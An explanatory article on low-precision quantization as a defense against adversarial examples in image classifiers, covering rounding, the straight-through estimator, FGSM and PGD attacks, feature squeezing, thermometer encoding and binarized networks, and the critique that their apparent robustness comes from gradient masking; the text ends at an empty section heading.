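# Low-precision quantization as an adversarial defense, and the gradient-masking objection

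## Quantized networks and adversarial examples

Quantizing a neural network means storing its numbers in fewer bits than the 16 or 32 normally used in training. According to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021), going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for these numbers by a factor of 4 and the computation for multiplying matrices by a factor of 16. Quantized networks therefore suit phones, home appliances and drones, which work under tight limits on time and power.

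An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that has been slightly and deliberately altered so that a network misclassifies it. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Some researchers have reported that quantization makes a network harder to fool, and others that it makes a network easier to fool. Still others think the reported gains in robustness only reflect a failure of the usual attacks. Most of the disagreement is about how rounding interacts with gradients, because training and attacking a network both depend on them.

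### Rounding to a few levels

The standard scheme is the uniform quantizer. It has a bit-width $b$, a step size $s$, and an integer zero-point $z$ whose job is to give the real number 0 an exact level of its own. For a real value $x$, Nagel and colleagues write

$$x_{\text{int}} = \text{clamp}\left(\text{round}(x/s) + z;\; 0,\; 2^b - 1\right), \qquad \hat{x} = s\,(x_{\text{int}} - z).$$

The clamp replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above $2^b - 1$ with $2^b - 1$. The hardware stores the integer $x_{\text{int}}$, which represents the real number $\hat{x}$. With $b$ bits there are $2^b$ levels, each a distance $s$ from the next. The values that round to a given level form its bucket, an interval of width $s$ around the level. The outermost buckets also include the values that the clamp cuts off. The quantizer is called "uniform" because its levels are evenly spaced. *A Survey of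 Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021) describes quantizers with unevenly spaced levels.

Quantizing the range from 0 to 6 with $b = 2$ and $z = 0$ gives four levels, 0, 2, 4 and 6, with a step size of 2. The value 2.7 becomes $2.7/2 = 1.35$, which rounds to the integer 1, representing 2. The rounding error is 0.7, and within the range it never exceeds half a step, here 1. The value 7.4 becomes 3.7, which rounds to 4 and is clamped to 3, representing 6. Nagel and colleagues call the error introduced by the clamp "clipping error". A larger step size would widen the range and reduce clipping, but it would also make the rounding coarser. With 8 bits over the same range, the step shrinks to about 0.024 and both problems mostly go away.

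If a small disturbance changes a value from 2.7 to 2.9, the quantizer still returns 2, which removes the disturbance. If the value becomes 3.1 instead, the quantizer returns 4, so a change of 0.4 in the input becomes a change of 2 in the output. Both effects occur in real networks, and which one dominates is disputed.

Engineers can apply the quantizer in different places. Input quantization rounds the pixels before they enter the network, for instance by cutting the number of bits per colour. Weight quantization rounds the parameters that the network has learned. Activation quantization rounds the intermediate values that each layer computes and hands on to the next. In the extreme case of a binarized network the weights, and often the activations, take only the values −1 and +1; a ternary network adds 0. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized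 Networks*, write weight quantization as the usual training problem with one extra constraint,

$$\min_{\mathbf{w} \in \mathcal{Q}^m} L(\mathbf{w}; \mathcal{D}),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $m$ is the number of weights and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the permitted set of values, $\{-1, 1\}$ in the binary case.

Which part of a network is quantized matters to an attacker. A perturbation enters through the pixels, so it must pass through any rounding of inputs or activations, which is repeated for every image. Rounded weights are fixed before the network runs, so if only the weights are quantized, the attacker can still differentiate the output with respect to the image in the ordinary way. For this reason, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) concentrate on activations in *Defensive Quantization*.

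The other choice is when to quantize. Post-training quantization rounds the values in a finished network, using little or no data. At 8 bits, a standard image network loses almost no accuracy. Nagel and colleagues report that ResNet-18's accuracy on the ImageNet photographs fell from 69.68% to 69.60% at 8 bits, and to 68.62% with 4-bit weights. Leaner architectures lose more, and EfficientNet lite fell from 75.42% to 71.24% with 4-bit weights. Activations are harder to quantize than weights. With 4-bit activations and full-precision weights, the best of their methods for choosing the range left ResNet-18 at 59.07%. For such low precisions, engineers use quantization-aware training, which includes the rounding during training so that the weights can adjust to it. It needs labelled data and more computing time.

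### Training through a staircase

A quantizer's graph is a staircase, flat within each bucket with a jump at each edge, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. This breaks ordinary training, which computes how the error changes with each weight by multiplying derivatives backwards through the layers, so a single zero factor makes the whole product zero. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, recall that early neural networks used hard-threshold units, and that researchers replaced them with smooth sigmoid units so that they could train by gradients.

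The usual way round the problem is the straight-through estimator (STE), a name that comes from the same paper. It keeps the rounding when the network computes its output, and treats the rounding as the identity function when it computes gradients:

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{round}(y)}{\partial y} = 1.$$

For the whole quantizer, clamp included, this gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial x} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q_{\min} \le x \le q_{\max}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

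where $q_{\min}$ and $q_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest levels. In the example above, 2.7 gets the output 2 and the derivative 1, while 7.4 gets the output 6 and the derivative 0. Lin and colleagues implement the trick in one line, $y = x + \text{stop\_gradient}[\text{Quantize}(x) - x]$. Going forward, the two $x$ terms cancel and leave the rounded value. Going backward, the software treats the bracket as a constant, so only the derivative of the first $x$ survives.

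The straight-through estimator is a heuristic, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, but it has some justification. Over many steps, a staircase rises at the same average rate as the line $y = x$, so a slope of 1 is about right for large changes in the input and wrong for small ones. With 256 levels, the steps are small enough that the approximation works even over short ranges. With two levels it is crude, yet networks do train with it.

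An attacker faces the same step function as in training, but wants the derivative of the error with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. The attacker can also use the straight-through estimator (STE) to approximate it.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

The term "adversarial example" dates from work by Szegedy and colleagues around 2014. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, give their formulation: for a classifier $f$ and an image $x$, find

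$$\min_{x'} \|x' - x\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') = \hat{y},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is a wrong label. In a targeted attack the attacker chooses the wrong label, and in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. Most evaluations turn the problem around. They fix a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make, and check whether a wrong answer exists within it.

The subscript $p$ specifies how the change is measured. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, regardless of how many values change, and the $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean distance. For example, each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). On a scale from 0 to 1, an $L_2$ budget of 1 lets the attacker change one value from 0 to 1, or change all 3,072 values by about 0.018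 each. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.018 allows only the second change. The common $L_\infty$ budget for such images is 8 on the 0–255 scale, which Lin and colleagues describe as hardly visible.

Real attackers do not have to limit how much they change an input. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them on the ground that a network that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

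*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes are enough, starting from a single linear unit that computes $w^\top x$. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes the unit's output by $w^\top \eta$. If no element of $\eta$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in magnitude, the most effective choice is $\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, which raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. With $n$ inputs and an average weight magnitude $m$, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though $\epsilon$ stays fixed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and, say, $m = 0.1$, the shift is about 9.6. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

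### Attacks that follow the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this explanation into an attack. Near a given image, they reasoned, a network behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are the gradient of the loss $L$ (the training error) with respect to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) therefore takes one full-sized step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right),$$

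where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y$ for the correct label. For logistic regression the step is exactly the worst one possible. For a deep network it is an approximation, but a damaging one: with a budget of 0.25 on a 0–1 scale, a network on the MNIST handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. FGSM was a fast method from the start, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) warns that it does not aim for the best perturbation.

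Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step length, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted perturbations, and $\Pi$ is a projection that brings the image back inside the budget. Under $L_\infty$ this means clipping each pixel value to within $\epsilon$ of its original. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and seven steps of length 2, so without clipping a pixel could move by as much as 14. They started each run at a random point within the budget. The $L_2$ version, as Gupta and Ajanthan describe it, follows the gradient itself instead of its sign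 and projects onto a ball.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture applies only to attackers who have a usable gradient. If a network rounds its activations and the attacker differentiates the rounding exactly, the gradient and its sign are both zero, so FGSM returns the original image, PGD stays at its random starting point, and the network looks almost perfectly robust.

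### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and a claim of robustness means little without one. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the architecture and all the weights. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows less, perhaps only the network's outputs. Carlini and colleagues insist on white-box testing, following the principle from cryptography that a defense should stay secure when its design is public. They also ask for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the specific defense.

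Black-box attacks are useful even to a tester with full access to the network, because they can work when its gradients are unusable. A transfer attack creates adversarial examples on a substitute network and tries them on the target. It works because different networks often make the same mistakes. More similar networks make better substitutes, so the obvious choice for attacking a quantized network is its full-precision version. Gupta and Ajanthan used this approach.

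Gradient-free attacks query the target itself. Some estimate the gradient numerically from the confidence scores. Doing this one pixel value at a time would take thousands of queries per step on a CIFAR-10 image, so a method called SPSA disturbs all the values at once with a random vector $z$. In the version Bengio and colleagues describe, which predates its use in attacks, the slope along coordinate $i$ is approximately

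$$\frac{L(x + z) - L(x - z)}{2 z_i},$$

and two evaluations serve for every coordinate. The estimate is noisy, but $z$ can be large enough to carry values over the edge of a bucket, where an exact derivative would report nothing. The Boundary Attack needs even less, only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves along the border between right and wrong answers towards the original, keeping the random steps that work. Carlini and colleagues say it often rivals the best white-box attacks in how small a perturbation it finds, at the price of many more queries.

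### Adversarial training

The best-known defense puts the attack into the training. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem of minimizing a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right].$$

The inner part uses PGD to approximate the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$ of each training image. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Training alternates between the two.

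The robustness gained from adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of the inner attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM losses, which reduced its error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that with large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples overfit to the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces and show no robustness against PGD.

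Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Adversarial training also requires a large network. Small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image, although ordinary training gave them decent accuracy. This is relevant to quantization because using fewer bits per weight also reduces capacity. But Mądry and colleagues varied the network's size and not its precision, so the robustness a low-bit network loses this way would have to be measured separately.

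### Why accuracy under attack is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. There are too many perturbations to check one by one. If pixels take whole values from 0 to 255 and each can change by up to 8 in either direction, a CIFAR-10 image has up to $17^{3072}$ permitted versions. An efficient general method is also unlikely to exist. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard for the usual budgets, even for a single-layer network.

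Researchers instead estimate robust accuracy by running attacks. A successful attack proves that an image has an adversarial example, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, because a better attack might have succeeded. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and stronger attacks give tighter bounds, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes.

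The results of Mądry and colleagues for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8, give an idea of how loose a bound can be:

| Attack | Where the examples come from | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy with the same adversarial training | 64.2% |
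| PGD, 7 steps | A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

All six rows describe the same network. Its robust accuracy is at most 45.8%, but a tester who tried only the last attack would have reported 86%. Running more attacks helps if their results are combined properly. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends counting an image as lost if any attack fools the network on it. If one attack succeeds on 30 of 100 images and another succeeds on 30 different ones, accuracy is 70% under either attack alone and 40% under both combined.

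Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that some of the images have no adversarial example within the perturbation budget. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardized benchmark of defenses, notes that this bound is often far below the true value. Exact verification determines whether an adversarial example exists for a given image and budget, but it is feasible only for small networks.

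Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found that overestimates of robustness are common even for conventionally trained networks, and traced some of them to numerical instability near zero and to points where the network has no derivative. Quantizing activations adds many such points. If a quantized network keeps more accuracy under PGD than its full-precision counterpart, it may be harder to fool, or PGD may work less well on it, and the accuracy alone is not enough to determine which.

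Proponents of quantization as a defense argue that rounding removes the adversarial perturbation, because a change too small to alter a rounded value has no effect on later computation. Lin and colleagues argue that rounding inside a network enlarges the perturbation, because by then it has grown enough across the layers to make values round differently. Gupta and Ajanthan conclude that the apparent robustness of binarized networks is false. Adversarial examples still exist, they find, and attacks miss them because the gradients are not useful for finding them.

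## The case for rounding the input

The simplest way to use quantization as a defense is to round the pixels, because this happens before any layer of the network can enlarge the perturbation. The main proposals, from 2017 and 2018, were feature squeezing, thermometer encoding, and a set of image transformations that includes rounding. Attacks designed for such defenses soon followed, including those in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and in Hashemi, Cusack and Keller's *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018). The robustness figures first reported for these defenses therefore cover only the attacks that their proposers tried.

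### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, start from the observation that images carry more detail than a classifier needs. People easily recognize most black-and-white pictures, yet a standard colour pixel can take about 16 million values, which gives an attacker a lot of room. Xu and colleagues reduce the number of bits per colour. For a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 and a target of $i$ bits, they compute

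$$\hat{x} = \frac{\text{round}\left((2^i - 1)\,x\right)}{2^i - 1}.$$

This is the uniform quantizer with a step size of $1/(2^i - 1)$ and a zero-point of 0. The rounded images stay on the 0–1 scale, so an already trained network can take them without modification, and the defense adds almost no computation.

Rounding to four bits leaves levels spaced 1/15 apart, or 17 on the 0–255 scale, so a pixel of 100 rounds to 102. If an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 raises this one to 108, it still rounds to 102. If the attacker lowers it to 92, it rounds to 85, and a change of 8 becomes one of 17.

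Xu and colleagues argue that rounding merges many different images into one and so shrinks the space that an attacker can search. A budget of 8 permits up to 17 values for each of the 3072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, or up to $17^{3072}$ versions of the image. Rounding to four bits puts those 17 values into at most two buckets, which leaves at most $2^{3072}$ versions. That is still far too many to check, and we can't tell from the count whether any of them fools the network.

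The argument is much stronger for the MNIST digits, which are nearly black and white already. With one bit per pixel, values below 0.5 become 0 and the rest become 1. The usual budget for MNIST is 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, so no pixel below 0.2 or above 0.8 can cross the threshold. For example, an attacker can raise a pixel of 0.1 to 0.4 at most, which still rounds to 0. The attacker can flip only the pixels in between, mostly the grey edges of the pen strokes. If 40 of an image's 784 pixels are in that band, the attacker can choose among $2^{40}$ versions, about a trillion, but cannot change the other 744 pixels after rounding. This protection does not depend on gradients, so it holds against any attack within the budget.

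### Accuracy on rounded images

To test the idea, Xu and colleagues took 100 correctly classified images from each of three datasets and attacked them with up to eleven methods. The attacker knew everything about the network except the rounding. One of the methods, BIM, is essentially PGD without the random starting point. The CW attacks, which Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, search for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label, here the class that follows the correct one in the list. There are versions for the $L_\infty$ distance, the $L_2$ distance and $L_0$, the number of pixels changed. The table gives accuracy without and with rounding.

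| Attack | MNIST, 1 bit | CIFAR-10, 4 bits | ImageNet, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.43% → 99.33% | 94.84% → 93.11% | 69.70% → 68.00% |
| FGSM | 54% → 92% | 15% → 21% | 1% → 5% |
| BIM | 9% → 87% | 8% → 29% | 0% → 4% |
| CW, $L_\infty$ | 0% → 100% | 0% → 69% | 0% → 66% |
| CW, $L_2$ | 0% → 83% | 0% → 84% | 10% → 84% |
| CW, $L_0$ | 0% → 0% | 0% → 7% | 0% → 38% |
| Average of all attacks | 13.00% → 62.70% | 2.27% → 44.82% | 2.78% → 52.11% |

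On MNIST, rounding fails completely against the $L_0$ attack. The attack changed about 5% of the pixels by almost the full range from black to white, and no threshold can undo a change that large.

On the colour images, rounding does much better against the CW attacks than against FGSM and BIM, which are older and simpler. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because FGSM and BIM make larger perturbations, but their measurements don't really support this for BIM. On CIFAR-10, BIM changed pixel values by at most 0.008, compared with 0.012 for the $L_\infty$ version of CW, and its perturbations were also smaller in $L_2$. Rounding still recovered far fewer of the BIM images.

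The BIM results matter most for the later debate because BIM is so similar to PGD. The changes of 0.008 on CIFAR-10 and 0.004 on ImageNet are about 2 and 1 on the 0–255 scale, well below the usual budget of 8. Even with changes this small and an attacker who did not know about the rounding, accuracy was only 29% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet. Finer rounding was worse on average. With five bits, average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell to 20.55%, although clean accuracy was 94.55%.

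Xu and colleagues also combined one-bit rounding with adversarial training on MNIST. Against FGSM with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 93.03% with rounding alone and 92.38% with FGSM-based adversarial training alone. Against PGD, adversarial training with PGD did better than rounding at budgets of 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.4 its accuracy fell to 14.84%, compared with 87.60% for rounding alone and 94.21% for the combination. This comparison is a bit unfair to adversarial training, because the model was trained with a budget of 0.3.

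Xu and colleagues do not recommend rounding as a defense on its own. They point out that an attacker who knows about one-bit rounding could set every pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51. A person would see a plain grey image, but the network would receive whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

### Using the rounding to detect attacks

What they propose instead is a detector. The network classifies each image twice, once as it arrived and once after squeezing, and the detector compares the two lists of class probabilities:

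$$\text{score} = \left\| g(x) - g(x_{\text{squeezed}}) \right\|_1,$$

where $g(x)$ is the list of probabilities for image $x$. The score adds up the absolute differences, so it runs from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for complete certainty about two different classes. Suppose a network with two classes gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the original image and 0.2 and 0.8 for the squeezed one. The score is then 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the image.

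The idea is that squeezing hardly affects an ordinary image but undoes an adversarial perturbation, so a large disagreement is suspicious. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the legitimate images in a training sample exceeded it, so they needed no adversarial examples to train the detector. Since one type of squeezing cannot catch every attack, they ran several and used the highest score. The other types were a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and (for colour images) non-local means, which averages similar patches of the image.

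The detection rates below count only adversarial examples that had fooled the network. The rows for individual attacks are for the best combination of squeezers.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best bit depth alone | 90.3% (1 bit) | 44.6% (4 bits) | 75.1% (3 bits) |
| 2×2 median filter alone | 86.8% | 83.6% | 81.6% |
| Best combination | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| – FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
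| – BIM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| – CW, $L_\infty$ | 100% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| – CW, $L_2$ | 100% | 100% | 91.5% |
| Legitimate images rejected | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the median filter alone had a detection rate of 83.6%, and adding rounding and non-local means raised this by less than one percentage point. The overall rate of about 85% is therefore little evidence of how well quantization works. Rounding outperformed the median filter only on MNIST. That was also the only dataset on which Xu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the detector, and they acknowledge that feature squeezing is "not immune to adversarial adaptation".

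### Thermometer encoding

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, ICLR 2018) makes a different argument for discretizing the input. The method builds on co-author Ian Goodfellow's earlier explanation that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, and is meant to break this linearity.

The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, gives an example with ten levels. A value of 0.72 lies in the eighth of ten equal buckets (0.7 to 0.8), so the digits from position 8 onward are 1 and the rest are 0, which gives 0000000111. A value of 0.75 lies in the same bucket and gets the same code. A value of 0.69 lies in the seventh bucket, so its code is 0000001111, which differs in one digit. The further apart two levels are, the more digits differ, so the code keeps the order of the levels,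 as the column in a thermometer does. A code with a single 1 marking the bucket would lose this order, because any two different levels would differ in exactly two digits.

Ordinary rounding already makes the input discrete, but it leaves one weight per pixel. If a unit multiplies a rounded pixel by $w$, its response is a staircase that follows the straight line $wx$, so over distances longer than a bucket the unit is still linear. Thermometer encoding gives each digit its own weight:

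$$\sum_{k=1}^{l} w_k\, \tau_k(x),$$

where $l$ is the number of levels and $\tau_k(x)$ is the $k$-th digit. The network can now learn a separate response to each level. With three levels, the codes from dark to bright are 111, 011 and 001. If the weights are −1, 1 and 0, the unit outputs 0 for dark, 1 for medium and 0 for bright. No single weight on the raw pixel can do this, because $wx$ can only rise or only fall as the pixel gets brighter. In the slides for their 2018 talk, Xu and colleagues describe thermometer encoding as "learnable bit depth reduction". The price is a larger input (30,720 digits for a CIFAR-10 image with ten levels) and a network that has to learn the new code from scratch.

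The encoding also blocks small changes, but only those that stay inside a bucket. With ten levels and a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker cannot move a pixel of 0.75 out of its bucket, but can lower a pixel of 0.72 to 0.689 and change its code. In each inner bucket, the attacker can change the code of every value outside the middle 37%. The spacing of the thresholds matters too. Researchers still use thermometer codes in weightless neural networks, which look up stored binary patterns instead of multiplying by weights. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) finds evenly spaced codes relatively stable when there are few thresholds, and warns that placing thresholds close together can make a network more sensitive to small perturbations.

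Buckman and colleagues tested their networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and reported higher accuracy on adversarial examples without a loss on clean ones. Ordinary PGD cannot take small steps through a discrete code, so they used a variant called LS-PGA, which moves through continuous mixtures of the codes that a pixel can reach within the budget. They also used it to generate the examples for adversarial training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives their CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 0.031:

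| Network | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, ordinary training | LS-PGA, white-box | 50% |
| Thermometer encoding, adversarial training | LS-PGA, white-box | 80% |
| Thermometer encoding, adversarial training | Transfer from an adversarially trained network without the encoding | 67% |

If the white-box results were reliable, thermometer encoding even without adversarial training would match the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network under seven-step PGD. It would add 30 points when combined with adversarial training.

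The transfer result is a reason for doubt, though. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one using examples made on a different network, but here the transfer attack did more damage. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 67%, and LS-PGA must have missed adversarial examples within the budget.

### Bit depth among other image transformations

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), a paper for the same 2018 conference, also tested plain rounding. It reduced ImageNet photographs to three bits per colour channel, a step of about 36 on the 0–255 scale, and compared this with four other ways of processing an image before classification: cropping and rescaling, JPEG compression, total variance minimization (rebuilding a simpler image from a random subset of its pixels) and image quilting (rebuilding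 it from small patches of clean images). The classifier was a ResNet-50, and the attacks were FGSM, an iterated FGSM, DeepFool (which looks for the nearest point where the predicted class changes) and the $L_2$ version of CW.

The first test applied the transformations to the inputs of a network trained on ordinary images, with an attacker who knew the network but not the transformation. The second test used a network retrained on transformed images and adversarial images made for the original network. Retraining greatly improved all five defenses. This suggests that they were weaker in the first test partly because the network had not been trained on transformed images, and not only because perturbations survived the transformation.

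The third test was harder because the attacker had access to the retrained network and made new adversarial images for it, still without using the transformation. Guo and colleagues found that bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression were weak defenses here, while the other three transformations let the network classify up to 50% of the adversarial images correctly.

Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness. Three-bit rounding always turns the same image into the same output, so an attacker needs to fool the network on only one version. Total variance minimization and quilting choose pixels or patches at random, so an attacker needs a perturbation that works for most of the possible results. They also argue that a strong transformation should be hard to differentiate, so that attackers cannot include it in their gradient calculations. Rounding meets that requirement, but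 the requirement concerns how hard adversarial examples are to find, whereas the one-bit MNIST argument concerns which changes can reach the network.

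## The case for binary, ternary and low-bit networks as a defense

Some researchers have proposed that a network with few bits in its weights and activations is harder to fool, a bolder claim than the one for rounding pixels. If that were true, engineers would get the defense without extra work, because they already quantize networks to save memory and power. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) ran what they believed was the first formal test of the idea, using the most extreme case, one bit per weight and activation. Later proposals used two to four bits, or combined several precisions.

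### Four versions of one network

Galloway and colleagues started with a small convolutional network from the tutorials for CleverHans, a software library of attacks. They kept the first layer in full precision but rounded every weight and activation in the hidden layers to −1 or +1, using the straight-through estimator to train through the rounding. The first layer had 64, 128 or 256 filters (small patterns that the layer slides over the image), and each later layer had twice as many.

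The comparison covered a full-precision network, a plain binary network and two variants of the binary one. The scaled variant multiplies the hidden-layer activations by a small learned scalar, which offsets the larger sums that binary weights produce. With 100 inputs of size 1, weights of ±1 can produce a sum of 100, whereas more typical full-precision weights of about 0.05 can produce only 5. On MNIST with 256 filters, the scalar cut the binary network's error on clean images from 2.3% to 1.2%, close to the full-precision network's 1.1%.

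The stochastic variant also has the scalar, and it draws the binary weights of its third convolutional layer at random every time it runs. Training keeps a real number $w$ behind each binary weight, and the network sets the weight to +1 with probability

$$p = \text{clip}\left(\frac{w+1}{2},\; 0,\; 1\right)$$

and to −1 otherwise. A weight with $w = 0.5$ is +1 in three runs out of four, and one with $w = 1$ is always +1. Other researchers had used random binarization during training. Galloway and colleagues left it switched on at test time, as a defense against attacks that take many steps. These networks needed three to four times as many passes through the training data as the ordinary binary ones.

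### Why one bit might help

One argument for this defense builds on Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that networks are easy to fool because they are too linear, so many tiny changes to the pixels add up. A unit that outputs only −1 or +1 is highly nonlinear, and most small changes to its input do not change its output.

Galloway and colleagues also argue that binary weights act as regularization, meaning any restriction that stops a network from fitting accidental details of its training data. Limiting each weight to two possible values is a severe restriction. To illustrate, they trained a tiny network on the logical AND of two inputs and judged that its decision boundary matched the true function better when the hidden layer was binarized.

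Their remaining argument is about gradients. They suspected that the property that makes binarized networks hard to train also makes them hard to attack. In the AND example, the slope of the output had sharp edges and peaks, and its shape kept changing during training. With twice as many hidden units, the slope nearly disappeared. An attacker following the slope would find two regions worth trying and then do no better than guessing.

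If the regularization argument is right, there are fewer adversarial examples near a given image. The gradient argument implies only that one kind of search will miss them. The non-linearity argument could support either conclusion, since a step function blocks small changes but also has no useful derivative. A toy problem with two inputs can't show which effect matters for images with hundreds or thousands of inputs, so the case depends on the measurements.

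### One learned number removes the gain

The table gives accuracy on MNIST for the networks with 256 filters and no adversarial training. The budgets are on the 0–1 scale.

| Network | Clean images | FGSM, budget 0.1 | FGSM, budget 0.3 | FGSM examples from a substitute, budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 98.9% | 74% | 17% | 73% |
| Plain binary | 97.7% | 89% | 78% | 39% |
| Scaled binary | 98.8% | 73% | 16% | 54% |

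Taken alone, the FGSM results favor the plain binary network. At a budget of 0.3, it kept 78% accuracy without adversarial training, more than the 70% that the full-precision network reached after FGSM-based adversarial training. The binary network's accuracy under attack also rose with the number of filters, from 59% at 64 to 70% at 128 and 78% at 256, while the full-precision network without adversarial training stayed at around 20%.

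The scaled network has the same one-bit weights and activations as the plain one and differs only in its small learned multiplier, yet its accuracy at 0.3 was 16%. If one-bit precision protected networks from FGSM, it should have protected this one too.

The last column comes from a transfer attack. Galloway and colleagues trained a small substitute network on 150 images and altered copies of them, labeled by the target network, and then made FGSM examples on the substitute. This should be a weaker attack than one that uses the target's own gradient, and it was for the full-precision network, whose accuracy was 73% under transfer and 17% under direct attack. For the plain binary network, transfer was the stronger attack at every size. With 64, 128 and 256 filters, accuracy was 59%, 70% and 78% under direct FGSM, but 46%, 55% and 39% under transfer. The transferred examples fooled the network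 on some images where direct FGSM had failed, so the robust accuracy of the largest plain binary network at this budget is at most 39%.

Galloway and colleagues suspected as much, and their discussion names two kinds of gradient masking in plain binary networks. They traced one of them to the logits, the class scores that a network computes before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. In the 64-filter network the logits were about four times larger than in the scaled or full-precision versions. With two classes and a gap of $d$ between their logits, the probability of the leading class and the factor that multiplies the gradient of the loss are

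$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad 1 - p = \frac{e^{-d}}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

A gap of 5 between the logits makes the factor $1 - p$ about 0.007. Multiplying the logits by four widens the gap to 20 and shrinks the factor to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small factor wouldn't weaken the attack in exact arithmetic. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability that close to 1 to exactly 1, so software that computes $1 - p$ gets 0 and the attack has no direction to follow.

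The effect resembles that of defensive distillation, an earlier defense that also inflated the logits and that Carlini and Wagner had already broken. Later attacks on quantized networks reversed the effect by dividing the logits by a suitable constant before computing the gradient.

The other kind of masking is the jagged, discontinuous gradient of the AND example. Galloway and colleagues think it is harder to overcome and gives even the scaled networks an advantage against targeted attacks. This makes the gradient argument odd, because their paper treats the same property as both a reason to use binary networks and a reason to distrust the results.

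### Binary networks with adversarial training

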